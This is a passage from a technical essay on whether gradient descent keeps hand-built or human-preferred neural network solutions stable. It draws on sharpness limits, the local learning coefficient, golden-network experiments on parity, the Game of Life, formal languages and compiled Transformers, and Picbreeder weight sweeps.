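With a small learning rate, the path with slightly larger starting weights came to carry the whole signal. With a larger one, training began in the same way, but the weights then started to oscillate and the signal spread to the other path until the sharpness fell to the limit. Kim and Lee saw the same change in a tanh network with two paths of three layers. At the larger learning rate, gradient descent leaves the asymmetric solution and can settle on a symmetric one, the opposite of what statement 4 would suggest.

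Stability also depends on how often a network receives gradients. *On the stability of learning* (2026) describes an experiment in which a two-layer network started close to the weights of the network it had to imitate. Calculations based on the Hessian predicted that learning would be unstable below a critical rate of incoming gradients. Learning was still unstable at 1.2 and 1.3 times this rate, but it was stable at twice the rate. A solution may fail to hold because of the training schedule, even if its sharpness is acceptable.

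### Which functions have a stable implementation

The limit on sharpness can rule out entire functions as well as particular implementations. Suppose the two-weight network has to multiply its input by a positive number $p$ instead of by 1. The exact solutions are $(a,p/a)$, and the curvature across the valley is $a^2+p^2/a^2$, which is at least $2p$. A learning rate of 0.1 sets the limit at 20, so no implementation is stable if $p$ is greater than 10.

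For two-layer ReLU networks, *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that some functions fail the stability condition at every learning rate. Liang, Qiao and colleagues derived a bound that also covers networks that do not fit the examples exactly. For an exact fit, it becomes

$$\sum_k |v_k|\,\lVert w_k\rVert\,g_k\le\frac{1}{\eta}-\frac{1}{2}$$

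Here $w_k$ and $v_k$ are the incoming and outgoing weights of hidden unit $k$. Each ReLU unit bends the function where the unit switches on, and the product $|v_k|\lVert w_k\rVert$ measures how sharp the bend is. The factor $g_k$ depends on the data. A larger learning rate lowers the right-hand side, so stable networks must compute smoother functions.

A unit can still have large weights without adding much to the sum if it is on for very few examples, because $g_k$ is then tiny. Liang and colleagues trained a network with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear rule with ten inputs. At a learning rate of 0.9, the sharpness stayed around the limit of 2.2, but each hidden unit was on for at most about 10% of the examples. The network fitted the noise, with an error of about 1.1 against the noise-free rule. With weight decay and a smaller learning rate, the error was about 0.06.

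This loophole widens as the number of inputs $d$ grows. For data spread evenly through a ball, the worst-case gap between training error and error on new examples shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ with the number of examples $n$. At that rate, halving the gap takes about 45 times as many examples with 10 inputs and 47 million times as many with 50. For networks with small weights, the known rate is $n^{-1/4}$, so halving the gap takes 16 times as many examples for any number of inputs. Stability alone is therefore a weak reason to expect good generalisation when there are many inputs.

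The arrangement of the data matters just as much. Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, proved that stable networks generalise better when the inputs lie on a few lines or planes. On the surface of a sphere, however, a separate hidden unit can pick out each example. If the inputs have length 1 and the labels are at most $D$ in size, some network with at most $n$ hidden units fits all $n$ examples with a sharpness of at most

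$$1+\frac{D^2+2}{n}$$

This holds for any labels, even random ones. In the experiments with 50 inputs, networks trained on points from a sphere fitted the noise almost completely. Their error against the true function was 1.02, compared with 0.07 for networks trained on points from 20 lines.

The theorem for spheres applies to the binary tasks of 1987, because rows of +1s and −1s all have the same length and so lie on a sphere after rescaling. With 100 examples and labels of +1 and −1, every labelling has an implementation with a sharpness of at most 1.03, which is stable for learning rates up to about 1.9. The stability limit therefore cannot exclude any rule on such inputs in ReLU networks, whether or not people would prefer it. The networks of 1987 used other kinds of units, so the exact numbers do not apply to them.

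### Tolerance to random changes

People also call a network stable if it keeps working when its weights change at random, without any further training. If we add independent noise with standard deviation $s$ to every weight, the average rise in the loss is approximately

$$\frac{s^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}H$$

where $\operatorname{tr}H$, the trace, is the sum of all the curvatures. With $s=0.1$, the loss rises by about 0.01 at (1, 1) and 0.125 at (5, 0.2). Neutral directions add nothing to the trace, so they do not reduce a network's tolerance to noise. Yet they are the very directions in which training fails to undo a displacement. A network can therefore be extremely tolerant of random changes even though training holds hardly any of its weights in place.

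A third meaning of stability is that the network still computes the same function after a perturbation. Both hard-threshold XOR networks described earlier still compute XOR on the four binary patterns if every weight and threshold changes at once by less than one-sixth each. They need no further training, because the changes are too small to push any unit across its threshold. Gradient descent could not correct the changes anyway, since the slope of a hard step is zero everywhere except at the threshold. If the 1987 claim were about this kind of stability, it would be false for these two networks when the perturbations are this small.

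### Rescaling changes sharpness but not the function

Many researchers have also used flatness to explain why trained networks generalise. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) challenged this explanation in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*. In a ReLU network, multiplying a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged for every input, but can make the sharpness arbitrarily large. The same is true of the two-weight network, where (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) compute the same function but have sharpness 2 and about 10,000. Sharpness measured at one setting of the weights therefore cannot determine how well the function generalises.

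The objection does not affect the stability limit, because gradient descent takes steps in the actual weights and so behaves differently at these two points. Cohen and colleagues likewise use sharpness to describe training, without claiming that it predicts generalisation. The bound for ReLU networks also still holds, because rescaling a unit does not change the product $|v_k|\lVert w_k\rVert$. But the objection does matter for testing statement 4, because whether training holds a hand-built network in place can depend on how its designer happened to scale the weights.

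One reply is to measure flatness in a way that rescaling cannot change, as *Minimum sharpness* (2021) and several other papers propose. In the two-weight network, we could compare functions by the lowest sharpness among their implementations, which is 2 for multiplication by 1 and $2p$ for multiplication by $p$. A survey, *Generalization Error in Deep Learning* (2018), traces the difficulty to the Bayesian arguments that first linked flatness to generalisation. Ordinary flatness depends on how we describe the weights, but those arguments rely on a measure of the difference between probability distributions that does not.

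### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that studies models with neutral directions, provides another measure. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) defines it using the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the solution's. If this volume is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^{\kappa}$ for small $\varepsilon$, in some cases with an additional logarithmic factor, then $\kappa$ is the coefficient. A smaller $\kappa$ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as $\varepsilon$ decreases.

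At any point in the two-weight valley, keeping the loss within $\varepsilon$ means the weights can move across the valley only by a distance proportional to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, but small movements along the valley are not limited. The volume is therefore proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, and the coefficient is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (5, 0.2). The valley is steeper at (5, 0.2), which makes the strip narrower there but does not change the exponent.

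*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) explains that, for a smooth valley like this one, the coefficient is half the number of non-neutral directions. In its small network, a change that fixed three free parameters raised the coefficient by 3/2. The tanh network that fits eight examples with 49 parameters would generally have a coefficient of 4, compared with 24.5 if it had no neutral directions.

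Researchers estimate the coefficient in large networks by sampling random changes to the weights and averaging the rise in the loss. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes the method, which draws changes that keep the loss low more often than others. The samples therefore spread less in steep directions. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, their variance is $1/(n\beta\lambda)$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\beta$ is a setting of the sampler. The average rise in the loss is then

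$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{n\beta\lambda}=\frac{1}{2n\beta}$$

The curvature cancels, and multiplying by $n\beta$ gives 1/2 for every non-neutral direction. With random noise of a fixed size, steep directions would instead dominate the average.

Bayesian learning gives each setting of the weights a probability based on the data. *Patterning* (2026) explains that the coefficient determines which of several solutions with equal loss this kind of learning favours. With 1,000 examples, reducing the coefficient by 1 makes the region around a solution roughly 1,000 times as probable, other things being equal. But *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that the theory is exact only for Bayesian learning and does not directly describe stochastic gradient descent. For example, the coefficient is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (5, 0.2), but at a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent stays near the first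 and moves away from the second.

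## Training that starts from a known correct solution

The curvature analysis shows how training affects small displacements, but not how large a displacement a real network can recover from. Several groups have tested this with a golden network, a network that already solves the task, usually because someone set its weights by hand. They train it further, sometimes after disturbing its weights, and check whether it still ends up with a correct solution. A solution's basin of attraction is the set of starting weights from which training reaches it. Statement 4 is right if human-preferred solutions usually have tiny basins or none at all.

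### Hand-built networks for parity and the Fourier transform

In *Are Efficient Deep Representations Learnable?*, Nye and Saxe (2018) built deep networks that compute parity with a tree of XOR gates. Each level combines neighbouring values from the level below in pairs, so 32 bits need 31 gates in five levels. Parity has the highest possible order, but each gate has order 2 and uses only two neighbouring values. These networks are therefore close to the kind of solution that the 1987 abstract describes.

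The researchers added normally distributed noise to the weights and then trained the network with Adam on 100,000 batches of 1,000 random rows. When the noise was small, the error fell to zero. When it was larger, the error stayed high and the network did not learn parity. The results were similar for rows of 16, 32, 64 and 128 bits.

Training therefore keeps this solution stable against small noise, which Pavel and colleagues also needed for their reversed learning. But the experiment measured errors, so it shows that the networks still computed the function, but not whether their weights returned to their old values. Some of the networks may not have needed the extra training, because steep sigmoid units tolerate small changes much as the threshold units in the XOR networks do.

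A simple calculation suggests why the basin is small. Suppose noise turns one gate in the first level from XOR into OR. The two differ only when both bits are 1, so the network still gets 75% of rows right. If $k$ first-level gates go wrong in this way, the share of correct answers is

$$\frac{1+2^{-k}}{2}$$

The network's accuracy is 51.6% with five faulty gates and 50.05% with ten. Repairing one gate hardly changes the loss while many others are still wrong, so training is almost as hard as learning parity from a random start.

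The layers also contain many connections that the tree does not use. If each XOR gate has two hidden units, the first layer for 32 bits uses only 64 of its 1,024 connections. In a follow-up experiment, Nye and Saxe kept the unused connections at zero. The basin grew, although training still failed from ordinary random starts. One likely reason the basin grew is that noise on unused connections adds up. About 16 of the 32 inputs are on in a typical row, so noise with standard deviation $s$ on every weight shifts a unit's weighted sum by about $4s$, while noise on only the unit's own two connections shifts it by about $s$. Here, excess capacity makes the human solution harder for training to keep, which supports the 1987 claim.

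Their second task was the discrete Fourier transform, which converts a list of $n$ numbers into the strengths of the waves that make it up. The transform is linear, so one layer with $n^2$ weights can compute it. The fast Fourier transform gets the same result in several steps, and its number of multiplications grows only as $n\log_2 n$. For $n=32$, $n\log_2 n$ is 160 and $n^2$ is 1,024.

In a network with several linear layers, the fast transform is one of many implementations of the same function, so the loss alone does not favour it. Nye and Saxe added a penalty on the absolute values of the weights to favour networks with few connections. They also used the exact gradient for unlimited data, so a shortage of examples could not be the cause of any failure.

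Even so, training recovered the fast transform only from starting weights close to the correct ones. When it did, setting the smallest weights to zero lowered the error, because their correct value is zero. After runs that started further away, removing any weights raised the error.

### A minimal network for the Game of Life

Unlike the parity network, which had many unused connections, the network studied in *It's Hard For Neural Networks to Learn the Game of Life* (Springer and Kenyon, 2020) had almost none. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are alive or dead. A cell with exactly three living neighbours (out of eight) is alive at the next step, a cell with two keeps its state, and every other cell is dead.

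Their smallest network has 25 adjustable parameters. Two ReLU filters scan each 3 × 3 window of the grid. If $m$ is the number of living neighbours and $c$ is 1 when the cell itself is alive, the filters in the hand-built solution compute

$$A=\max(0,\;m+0.1c-3),\qquad B=\max(0,\;m+c-2)$$

A third ReLU unit outputs $\max(0,\,B-10A)$, and a final unit turns this into a probability close to 0 or 1.

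| Living neighbours | Cell now | $A$ | $B$ | $B-10A$ | Cell next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alive | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 2 | dead | 0 | 0 | 0 | dead |
| 2 | alive | 0 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| 3 | dead | 0 | 1 | 1 | alive |
| 3 | alive | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | alive |
| 4 | alive | 1.1 | 3 | −8 | dead |

This solution is local, and it is symmetric because it treats all neighbours and all positions alike. Training rarely finds a solution of this size. Only three of 64 randomly initialised networks (about 4.7%) learned the rule perfectly. With at least three times as many filters, more than half succeeded, so spare capacity again made a correct solution easier to reach. The success rate of the smallest networks also rose to 14% when each cell in the training grids was alive with probability 0.35, instead of a probability that varied from grid to grid.

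Springer and Kenyon then took one network that had succeeded, reversed the sign of a randomly chosen weight in its trained solution, and trained it again. About 90% of 128 such runs failed. When they reversed one sign in the same network's starting weights instead, about 20% of runs failed.

The 90% figure supports statement 4 less strongly than it appears to, because a sign flip moves a weight by twice its size, which is not a small perturbation. Small random changes to all the trained weights had little effect. Springer and Kenyon argue that a sign flip is a modest change because the trained weights are typically small, but they also use the size of those weights to explain why the random changes were harmless. The sample is also narrow, since all the runs began from one trained solution with 25 parameters, which allows at most 25 different ways to flip a sign.

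In the hand-built solution, flipping the sign of a single weight can leave the network unable to recover through training. If the third unit's weight on $B$ changes from 1 to −1, its weighted sum becomes $-B-10A$, which is never positive, so the unit's output and slope are both 0 for every cell. Backpropagation then passes no error signal to the weights below, and the network can only give the same answer for every cell. A larger network might have another unit that could take over. This kind of failure comes from a lack of spare capacity, whereas the 1987 claim is about networks with too much of it.

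### A convolutional network inside a dense one

The best evidence on local, symmetric solutions in networks with many spare weights comes from *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and colleagues, 2019). They trained a convolutional network to classify small colour photographs and saved copies of it during training. They then rewrote each copy as a fully connected network that computed the same function. In this dense version, the connections outside the original windows start at zero, and the weights that convolution had kept equal can change separately. They trained each dense network for another 100 passes through the data, using stochastic gradient descent without momentum or weight decay, which is closer to the generalised delta rule than Adam is.

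The dense networks stayed close to the convolutional solution. The norm of the weights outside the windows never exceeded 8% of the norm of all the weights, so those weights made up less than 1% of the sum of squares. The weights inside the windows hardly changed. Test accuracy improved during the extra training, and dense networks copied from the convolutional network about 20 passes into its training ended up more accurate than the finished convolutional network, which reached about 72%. Even a dense copy of the untrained convolutional network reached 62.5%, compared with 57.5% for a dense network with an ordinary random start.

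d'Ascoli and colleagues contrast the 8% with a figure of about 97% for an ordinary dense network. This comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because most connections in a dense network lie outside the windows, so the figure would be high even before training. The late copies are weak evidence too, since their training loss was already low and the gradient had little reason to move them. The early copies tell us more because they still had a lot to learn, yet they kept most of their convolutional structure.

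The experiment counts against a stronger reading of statement 4, in which training drives networks with excess capacity away from symmetric, local solutions. It does not test whether training reverses a disturbance to the weights, because nobody disturbed them.

### When the loss favours a different network

In the parity and Life tasks, every example has a definite correct answer, so a golden network has almost the lowest possible loss. Its loss can be further from the minimum when the correct output is a probability and the network learns from a limited sample.

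In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) studied strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, such as aaabbb. A network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. After each a, there is a 30% chance that the b's begin. After the first b, a network that has counted the a's can predict the rest with certainty.

They built a golden LSTM, a kind of network that carries a memory from one symbol to the next. One memory value goes up by 1 for each a and down by 1 for each b, so the network is correct for every $n$. They also trained networks of the same size from random starts, using 3,360 combinations of settings. The best of these was correct for every $n$ up to 72, although its training strings only went up to $n = 21$. At $n = 73$, it began to accept strings with one b too few. Its accuracy on strings with $n$ up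 to 1,500 was 77.3%.

Lan and colleagues calculated the training loss at a grid of points on a plane through the golden network's weights, and did the same for the best trained network. They did not train the golden network. The table gives the lowest loss they found around each network. In the table, the L1 penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty is 0.1 times the sum of their squares.

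| What the loss includes | Near the golden network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Prediction error and L1 | 250 | 16.7 |
| Prediction error and L2 | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

The golden network scores no better than the trained one on the first three losses. When the loss is prediction error alone, the two tie, and the loss was slightly lower, at 0.357, near another network trained without a penalty or early stopping. The golden network scores better only on description length, which was also the only objective for which it was the lowest point on the plane through it.

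The L1 and L2 results depend on how Lan and colleagues built the network. They used weights of 127 to keep the LSTM's gates fully open or shut, and one such weight adds 16,129 to the sum of squares. This makes the penalty far larger than the prediction error, so it would favour almost any network with smaller weights. The results support statement 4 for penalised training of this implementation, but they don't show that training disfavours counting. A plane also covers only two of the many directions in which the weights can move.

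### Measuring a network in bits

The last row of the table is the minimum description length objective, which favours the smallest total number of bits needed to encode the network and the data, as in Marty and colleagues' compression account.

Lan and colleagues count the network's bits by writing each weight as a fraction. One bit gives the sign. The numerator and denominator each get a code made of a 1 for each binary digit, then a 0, then the digits themselves. The number 2 is 10 in binary, so its code is 11010, and 5 is 101, so its code is 1110101. With the sign bit, a weight of 2/5 takes 13 bits.

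| Weight | Fraction | Length in bits | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 | 7 | 1 |
| 127 | 127/1 | 19 | 16,129 |
| 0.1 | 1/10 | 13 | 0.01 |
| 0.02234 | 1117/50000 | 57 | 0.0005 |

L2 penalises large weights, while description length penalises weights that take many bits to specify. A weight of 0.02234 adds almost nothing to the L2 penalty, but it takes three times as many bits to specify as a weight of 127.

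This difference matters because frequencies in a sample can deviate by chance from those in the language. Suppose that 30% of all strings in a language are "ab", but 32% of the strings in a sample of 500 are. A network that predicts 32% describes the sample in about 0.7 fewer bits than one that predicts 30%, so training on prediction error alone favours the wrong value. If a single weight stored this probability, changing it from 3/10 to 8/25 would add 6 bits to the network's description, so minimising description length would keep 3/10. If the share were still 32% among 5,000 strings, the change would save 6.8 bits, more than the 6 it adds, and that much evidence would justify making it.

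### Training golden networks on six languages

In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) started a search from golden networks for six small languages. Each network had to give the exact probability of each possible next symbol. Three of the golden networks had versions suitable for gradient descent, and the group trained these for 1,000 passes using Adam and a penalty strength of 1. The table shows how far the loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical minimum.

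| Language | Golden network (%) | No penalty (%) | L1 (%) | L2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ a's, then $n$ b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $n$ a's, $n$ b's, then $n$ c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Matched brackets of one kind | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Every network got worse, which supports statement 4. But without a penalty, training changed the weights very little. For the first language, the sum of squared weights rose only from 719 to 729, but the description of the weights grew from 274 bits to 5,524 because training replaced simple fractions with nearby values that take much longer to write down.

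Abudy and colleagues attribute the drift to overfitting, meaning that the networks fitted accidents in the sample. Overfitting explains the runs without a penalty, where the loss on the training strings fell below the golden network's. It does not explain five of the six runs with L1 or L2, where the training loss rose, so the penalty was pulling the weights away from a good fit. A weaker penalty might have moved them less.

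Gradient descent could not use description length as its objective, because a slight change to a weight can make its fraction much longer or shorter, so the length has no useful slope. The group tested this objective only with a genetic algorithm, which randomly changes a population of networks and tends to keep those with better scores. The next table again shows how far the test loss ended above the theoretical minimum, for searches that started from copies of the golden network and could change only its weights and biases.

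| Language | Description length (%) | L1 (%) | L2 (%) | No penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ a's, then $n$ b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Matched brackets of one kind | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Matched brackets of two kinds | 0.0 | 2.8 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Nested sums, such as ((1+1)+1) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 5.1 | 21.3 |
| A small fragment of English | 0.8 | 12.7 | 39.3 | 38.4 |

Description length did at least as well as the other objectives in every row. However, the percentages in the last three rows depend partly on the value chosen to replace zero probabilities. Networks found with the other three objectives gave some valid symbols a probability of zero, which makes the loss infinite, so Abudy and colleagues replaced each zero with $10^{-10}$.

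Minimizing description length preserved the networks' function better than their implementation. The search replaced the hand-built network for nested sums, which took 967 bits to describe, with a 635-bit network that predicted the test strings equally well. When the search could also change the architecture, the English network shrank from 870 bits to 414, but its test loss rose to 2% above the minimum and it assigned zero probability to a valid symbol. So even minimizing description length can lead away from a correct solution if it saves enough bits.

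### Transformers with compiled weights

A compiler can produce golden networks by translating a program into weights. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents such a compiler for Transformers and proves conditions under which the compiled weights are a local optimum. The theorems cover only the layers that apply the program's rules, trained with a weight penalty to reproduce each intermediate step of the program.

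A program is minimal for the training set if removing any rule, or any condition in a rule, would change its output for some training input. If the program is minimal, slightly changing any single compiled weight will raise the loss. If it isn't, at least one weight can change without raising the loss. The theorems do not cover changes to several weights at once, so they do not guarantee that training would undo a random displacement of the weights.

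Two programs for parity show the difference. One counts the 1s and looks up whether the total is odd or even. If no training row has more than 20 bits, no example uses the rule for a total of 27, so the data doesn't constrain that rule. The other program reads along the row and flips a stored bit at every 1, using the same few rules at any length. When Shaw and colleagues trained networks on the intermediate steps of each program, the networks trained on the second program worked on rows of 21 to 40 bits, while those trained on the first failed when a row had more 1s than any training example. Training can thus preserve the parts of a golden network that the examples use, while leaving other parts free to change.

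*Tracr* (2023), which describes an earlier compiler, cautions that results for compiled Transformers may not apply to trained ones, because compiled networks are always simpler.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) later tested whether gradient descent can find short descriptions given a smooth version of the objective. The paper gave each weight a small range of likely values instead of one exact value, so a network takes few bits to describe if its weights cluster around a few shared values. It applied this method to a 42-layer Transformer for parity, with training rows of up to 20 bits and test rows of 21 to 40.

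| Starting weights | Objective | Bits to describe the weights | Correct on longer rows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction error only | – | 56.4 |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 60.4 |
| Compiled from a program | Description length | 870 | 100 |

All three networks classified every training row correctly. The objective strongly favours the compiled solution, yet gradient descent from a random start reached a network whose description was more than 3,000 times as long. Abudy and colleagues argue that the objective is the main obstacle to learning exact rules, but in this experiment the objective was suitable and the search still failed. As with the parity trees of Nye and Saxe, training from ordinary starting weights may be unable to reach a correct solution with a very low loss. The comparison does not show how far the compiled weights could be moved before training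 no longer restored them.

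## Networks with the same output and different internal organisation

In the golden-network experiments, researchers disturbed a network's weights to see whether further training would repair them. Another test is to change a weight, leave it changed, and see how the output changes. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that this test reveals how a network has organised what it learned, and that two networks with the same output can be organised very differently.

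### Two networks that draw the same skull

Each network in their study draws a single picture. It receives the position of a pixel and gives the pixel's colour:

$$(h,s,v)=F(x,y,d,1)$$

The coordinates $x$ and $y$ run from −1 to 1, $d=1.4\sqrt{x^2+y^2}$ measures the distance from the centre, and the constant 1 acts as a bias. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, so the picture shows the network's whole function. Colouring each pixel by the value of one hidden unit maps what that unit computes.

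One of the skulls came from Picbreeder, a website that let people breed pictures without setting them a target. It ran from 2008 until around 2016. A visitor saw 15 pictures at a time and chose one or more as parents. The program then randomly changed the networks that produced them, adjusting weights and sometimes adding units or connections, and showed the next 15. Visitors could publish a picture, and others could continue breeding from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset with the ancestry of 9,758 of the published pictures.

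The units in these networks use several different functions, including sines and bell-shaped curves. A bell curve centred on $x=0$ has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so one such unit can make everything that depends on it symmetric.

Kumar and colleagues rewrote the irregular network that produces the skull image as an ordinary layered network that computes exactly the same image. They then trained a second network with the same 12-layer layout from random weights, using gradient descent on all 65,536 pixels for 100,000 steps. Its skull looks the same as the bred network's.

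This is an unusually direct test of statement 3 on the implementation reading. The layout could represent the bred solution exactly, but training found a different one. Training also needed the extra connections to produce the skull. When Kumar and colleagues trained networks with the bred network's original sparse wiring, all three runs got stuck, as most of the smallest Game of Life networks did.

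The maps of the hidden units look very different in the two networks. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists. The bred network has only 24 different maps, because many units pass a value on to the next layer unchanged. Some units correspond to the overall shape of the skull, and others to the eyes, nose or mouth. The trained network's maps are a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, and the two sides match only in the final picture. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple.

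They call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network encodes one regularity in several separate pieces, such as one for each side of the skull. "Entangled" means that regularities that should be independent interfere with one another. The bred network comes close to the opposite, a unified factored representation, which encodes each regularity once and keeps independent ones apart.

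### Changing one weight at a time

A weight sweep changes one weight over a range of values and records the picture at each step. The sweeps of the bred skull that Kumar and colleagues show make orderly changes. For example, one widens the mouth, and another makes the skull appear to wink, which breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the picture in order. In the bred apple, sweeping one weight swings the stem around the top of the fruit.

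Varying the weights of the network trained to produce the skull distorts the image and almost always breaks its symmetry. In the network trained to produce the apple, varying some weights changes the size of the fruit but also changes the stem.

A sweep tests something different from the kinds of stability discussed so far. Neither network returns to its old weights, because no training follows, and neither keeps drawing the same picture. What may survive is a property of the picture, such as its symmetry. The argument that sweeps reveal internal organisation has three premises:

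1. Two networks can produce the same output and still be organised differently.
2. If a network encodes a regularity once and uses it wherever it applies, the regularity survives changes to single weights.
3. Changes to single weights in the trained network destroy the skull's symmetry.

The conclusion is that the trained network does not encode the symmetry once.

### Testing the argument

Premise 1 is true. The two XOR networks described earlier show it for four binary patterns, and the skulls show it for thousands of pixels, apart from small errors in colour.

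Premise 2 needs a qualification. Suppose a picture's brightness at horizontal position $x$ is $|x|$, so it is dark in the middle and brighter towards both sides. One network computes $|x|$ with a single V-shaped unit. Another adds the outputs of two ReLU units, $\max(0,x)$ for the right side and $\max(0,-x)$ for the left. In both networks, all the output weights are 1.

| Change | Brightness at $x=-0.5$ | Brightness at $x=0.5$ |
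|---|---|---|
| None, in either network | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One-unit network: output weight becomes 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Two-unit network: right-hand output weight becomes 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One-unit network: hidden unit's bias becomes 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The second and third rows are consistent with the premise. But in the last row, changing the single unit's bias moves the whole pattern sideways, so the picture is no longer symmetric about its centre. When a network encodes a regularity once, it depends on a few weights, and changing one of them can destroy the regularity everywhere. The premise therefore holds for most weights at best, and the important measure is the proportion of weights whose change breaks the symmetry.

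That proportion also depends on the available units. No single ReLU unit can compute $|x|$. A ReLU network can get nearly the same benefit by computing the two halves of $|x|$ in separate units, adding them in a third, and passing only that sum to later layers, because then only the weights around those three units can break the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues also trained networks made entirely of ReLU units, whose maps contained erratic fine patterns that cancelled out in the final picture.

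For premise 3, Kumar and colleagues illustrated sweeps that showed each network at its best but were still typical of the majority, and they published all the others. They judged the results by eye, which makes the size of the changes a problem because, as with sharpness, the effect of changing a weight by a fixed amount depends on how the weights are scaled.

For symmetry, one can remove this dependence. Any change in brightness, $\Delta(x)$, is the sum of a part that is equal on the two sides and a part that is opposite:

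$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\Delta(x)+\Delta(-x)}{2}+\frac{\Delta(x)-\Delta(-x)}{2}$$

In the two-unit network, raising the right-hand weight to 1.2 adds $0.2\max(0,x)=0.1|x|+0.1x$, so the two parts are equally large. In the one-unit network, raising the output weight adds $0.2|x|$, so the second part is zero. For small changes, the proportions don't depend on the size of the change or the scale of the weight. Averaging the proportions over all the weights would compare the two skulls more fairly than looking at pictures.

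Even if all three premises hold, they do not show that the difference in organisation affects generalisation. The trained network fits the picture, and training covered every pixel, so there was no unseen part of the skull for it to get wrong. A symmetric organisation would not have lowered its loss. To test for an effect on generalisation, one could leave one eye socket out of the training pixels and see what the network draws there.

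The demand for separate controls is harder to justify than the demand for symmetry. The skull's symmetry is visible in the training data, but nothing in a single picture shows that a jaw can open or an eye can close. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the shortest description of one skull might not include a separate control for either. They see the bred networks as evidence that a search can find useful controls without examples of them, although the people who bred the pictures had seen many faces.

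Kumar and colleagues also argue that fractured networks will be worse at learning new tasks and producing new ideas, because small changes to their weights mostly destroy regularities instead of building on them. This is plausible, but their experiments do not measure it.

### Other ways to explain the difference

One objection is that the trained network might be well organised, but with meaningful features represented by mixtures of units rather than by individual units. In one of two checks, Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the mixtures that vary most across the picture, and drew a map of each. These maps were slightly tidier than those of the individual units but much less tidy than the bred network's.

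They also moved a random column of a weight matrix in a random direction, which is equivalent to changing one weight after a random rotation of the units. The bred skull still changed in meaningful ways and stayed symmetric, while the trained one became distorted.

The random directions are good evidence about symmetry. If the weights could be described so that every small change kept the picture symmetric, any mixture of those changes would too. The random directions are weaker evidence about separate controls, because a random direction would alter the mouth and the eyes together even in a network with one weight for each.

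The comparison is also limited to three pictures and very small networks. The bred examples may not be exceptional, though. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune that found Picbreeder networks commonly had separate controls for features such as the size of an apple and the angle of its stem.

A more serious difficulty is that the same study found these networks had become resistant to harmful mutations. Breeding repeatedly changes the networks' weights at random, and over many generations the networks that tolerate these changes leave more descendants. Suppose a visitor sees an unchanged parent and 14 mutants. If each mutant has a 60% chance of still looking good, the visitor will almost certainly have a good mutant to choose. If the chance is only 10%, there is a 23% chance that all 14 are ruined.

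A weight sweep is therefore close to a test that the bred network's ancestors passed repeatedly but that the trained network never faced during gradient descent. The bred network's organisation is still real, and selection for tolerance may have produced it. But this difference in history makes it hard to tell whether the cause was the absence of a target, the visitors' taste or the constant mutation. A fairer comparison would include a network trained with random noise on its weights.

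Kumar and colleagues emphasize the order in which features were discovered more. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, well before anything resembled a skull, and later pictures inherited it. They also cite a 2011 study by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley that used the same kind of evolution to try to reproduce Picbreeder images as fixed targets. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. Those networks also went through mutation and selection, so mutation alone does not guarantee a compact network, though a larger network is not necessarily more fractured.

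Earle and colleagues rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models that look at the pictures and choose the parents. This could help separate the effects of human taste and mutation, because the rest of the procedure stays almost the same. So far they have compared the pictures and their family trees, and found that published pictures changed more from one to the next when people chose the parents than when AI models did. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. Sweeping the weights of the networks that the AI models bred would be a natural next step.

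### A score based on changing weights

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, turned the sweeps into a number. They add 0.5 to one non-zero weight, draw the new picture, and ask an AI model that can interpret images to compare it with the original. The score is the fraction of weights that pass:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{weights whose change preserves the meaning of the picture}}{\text{all non-zero weights}}$$

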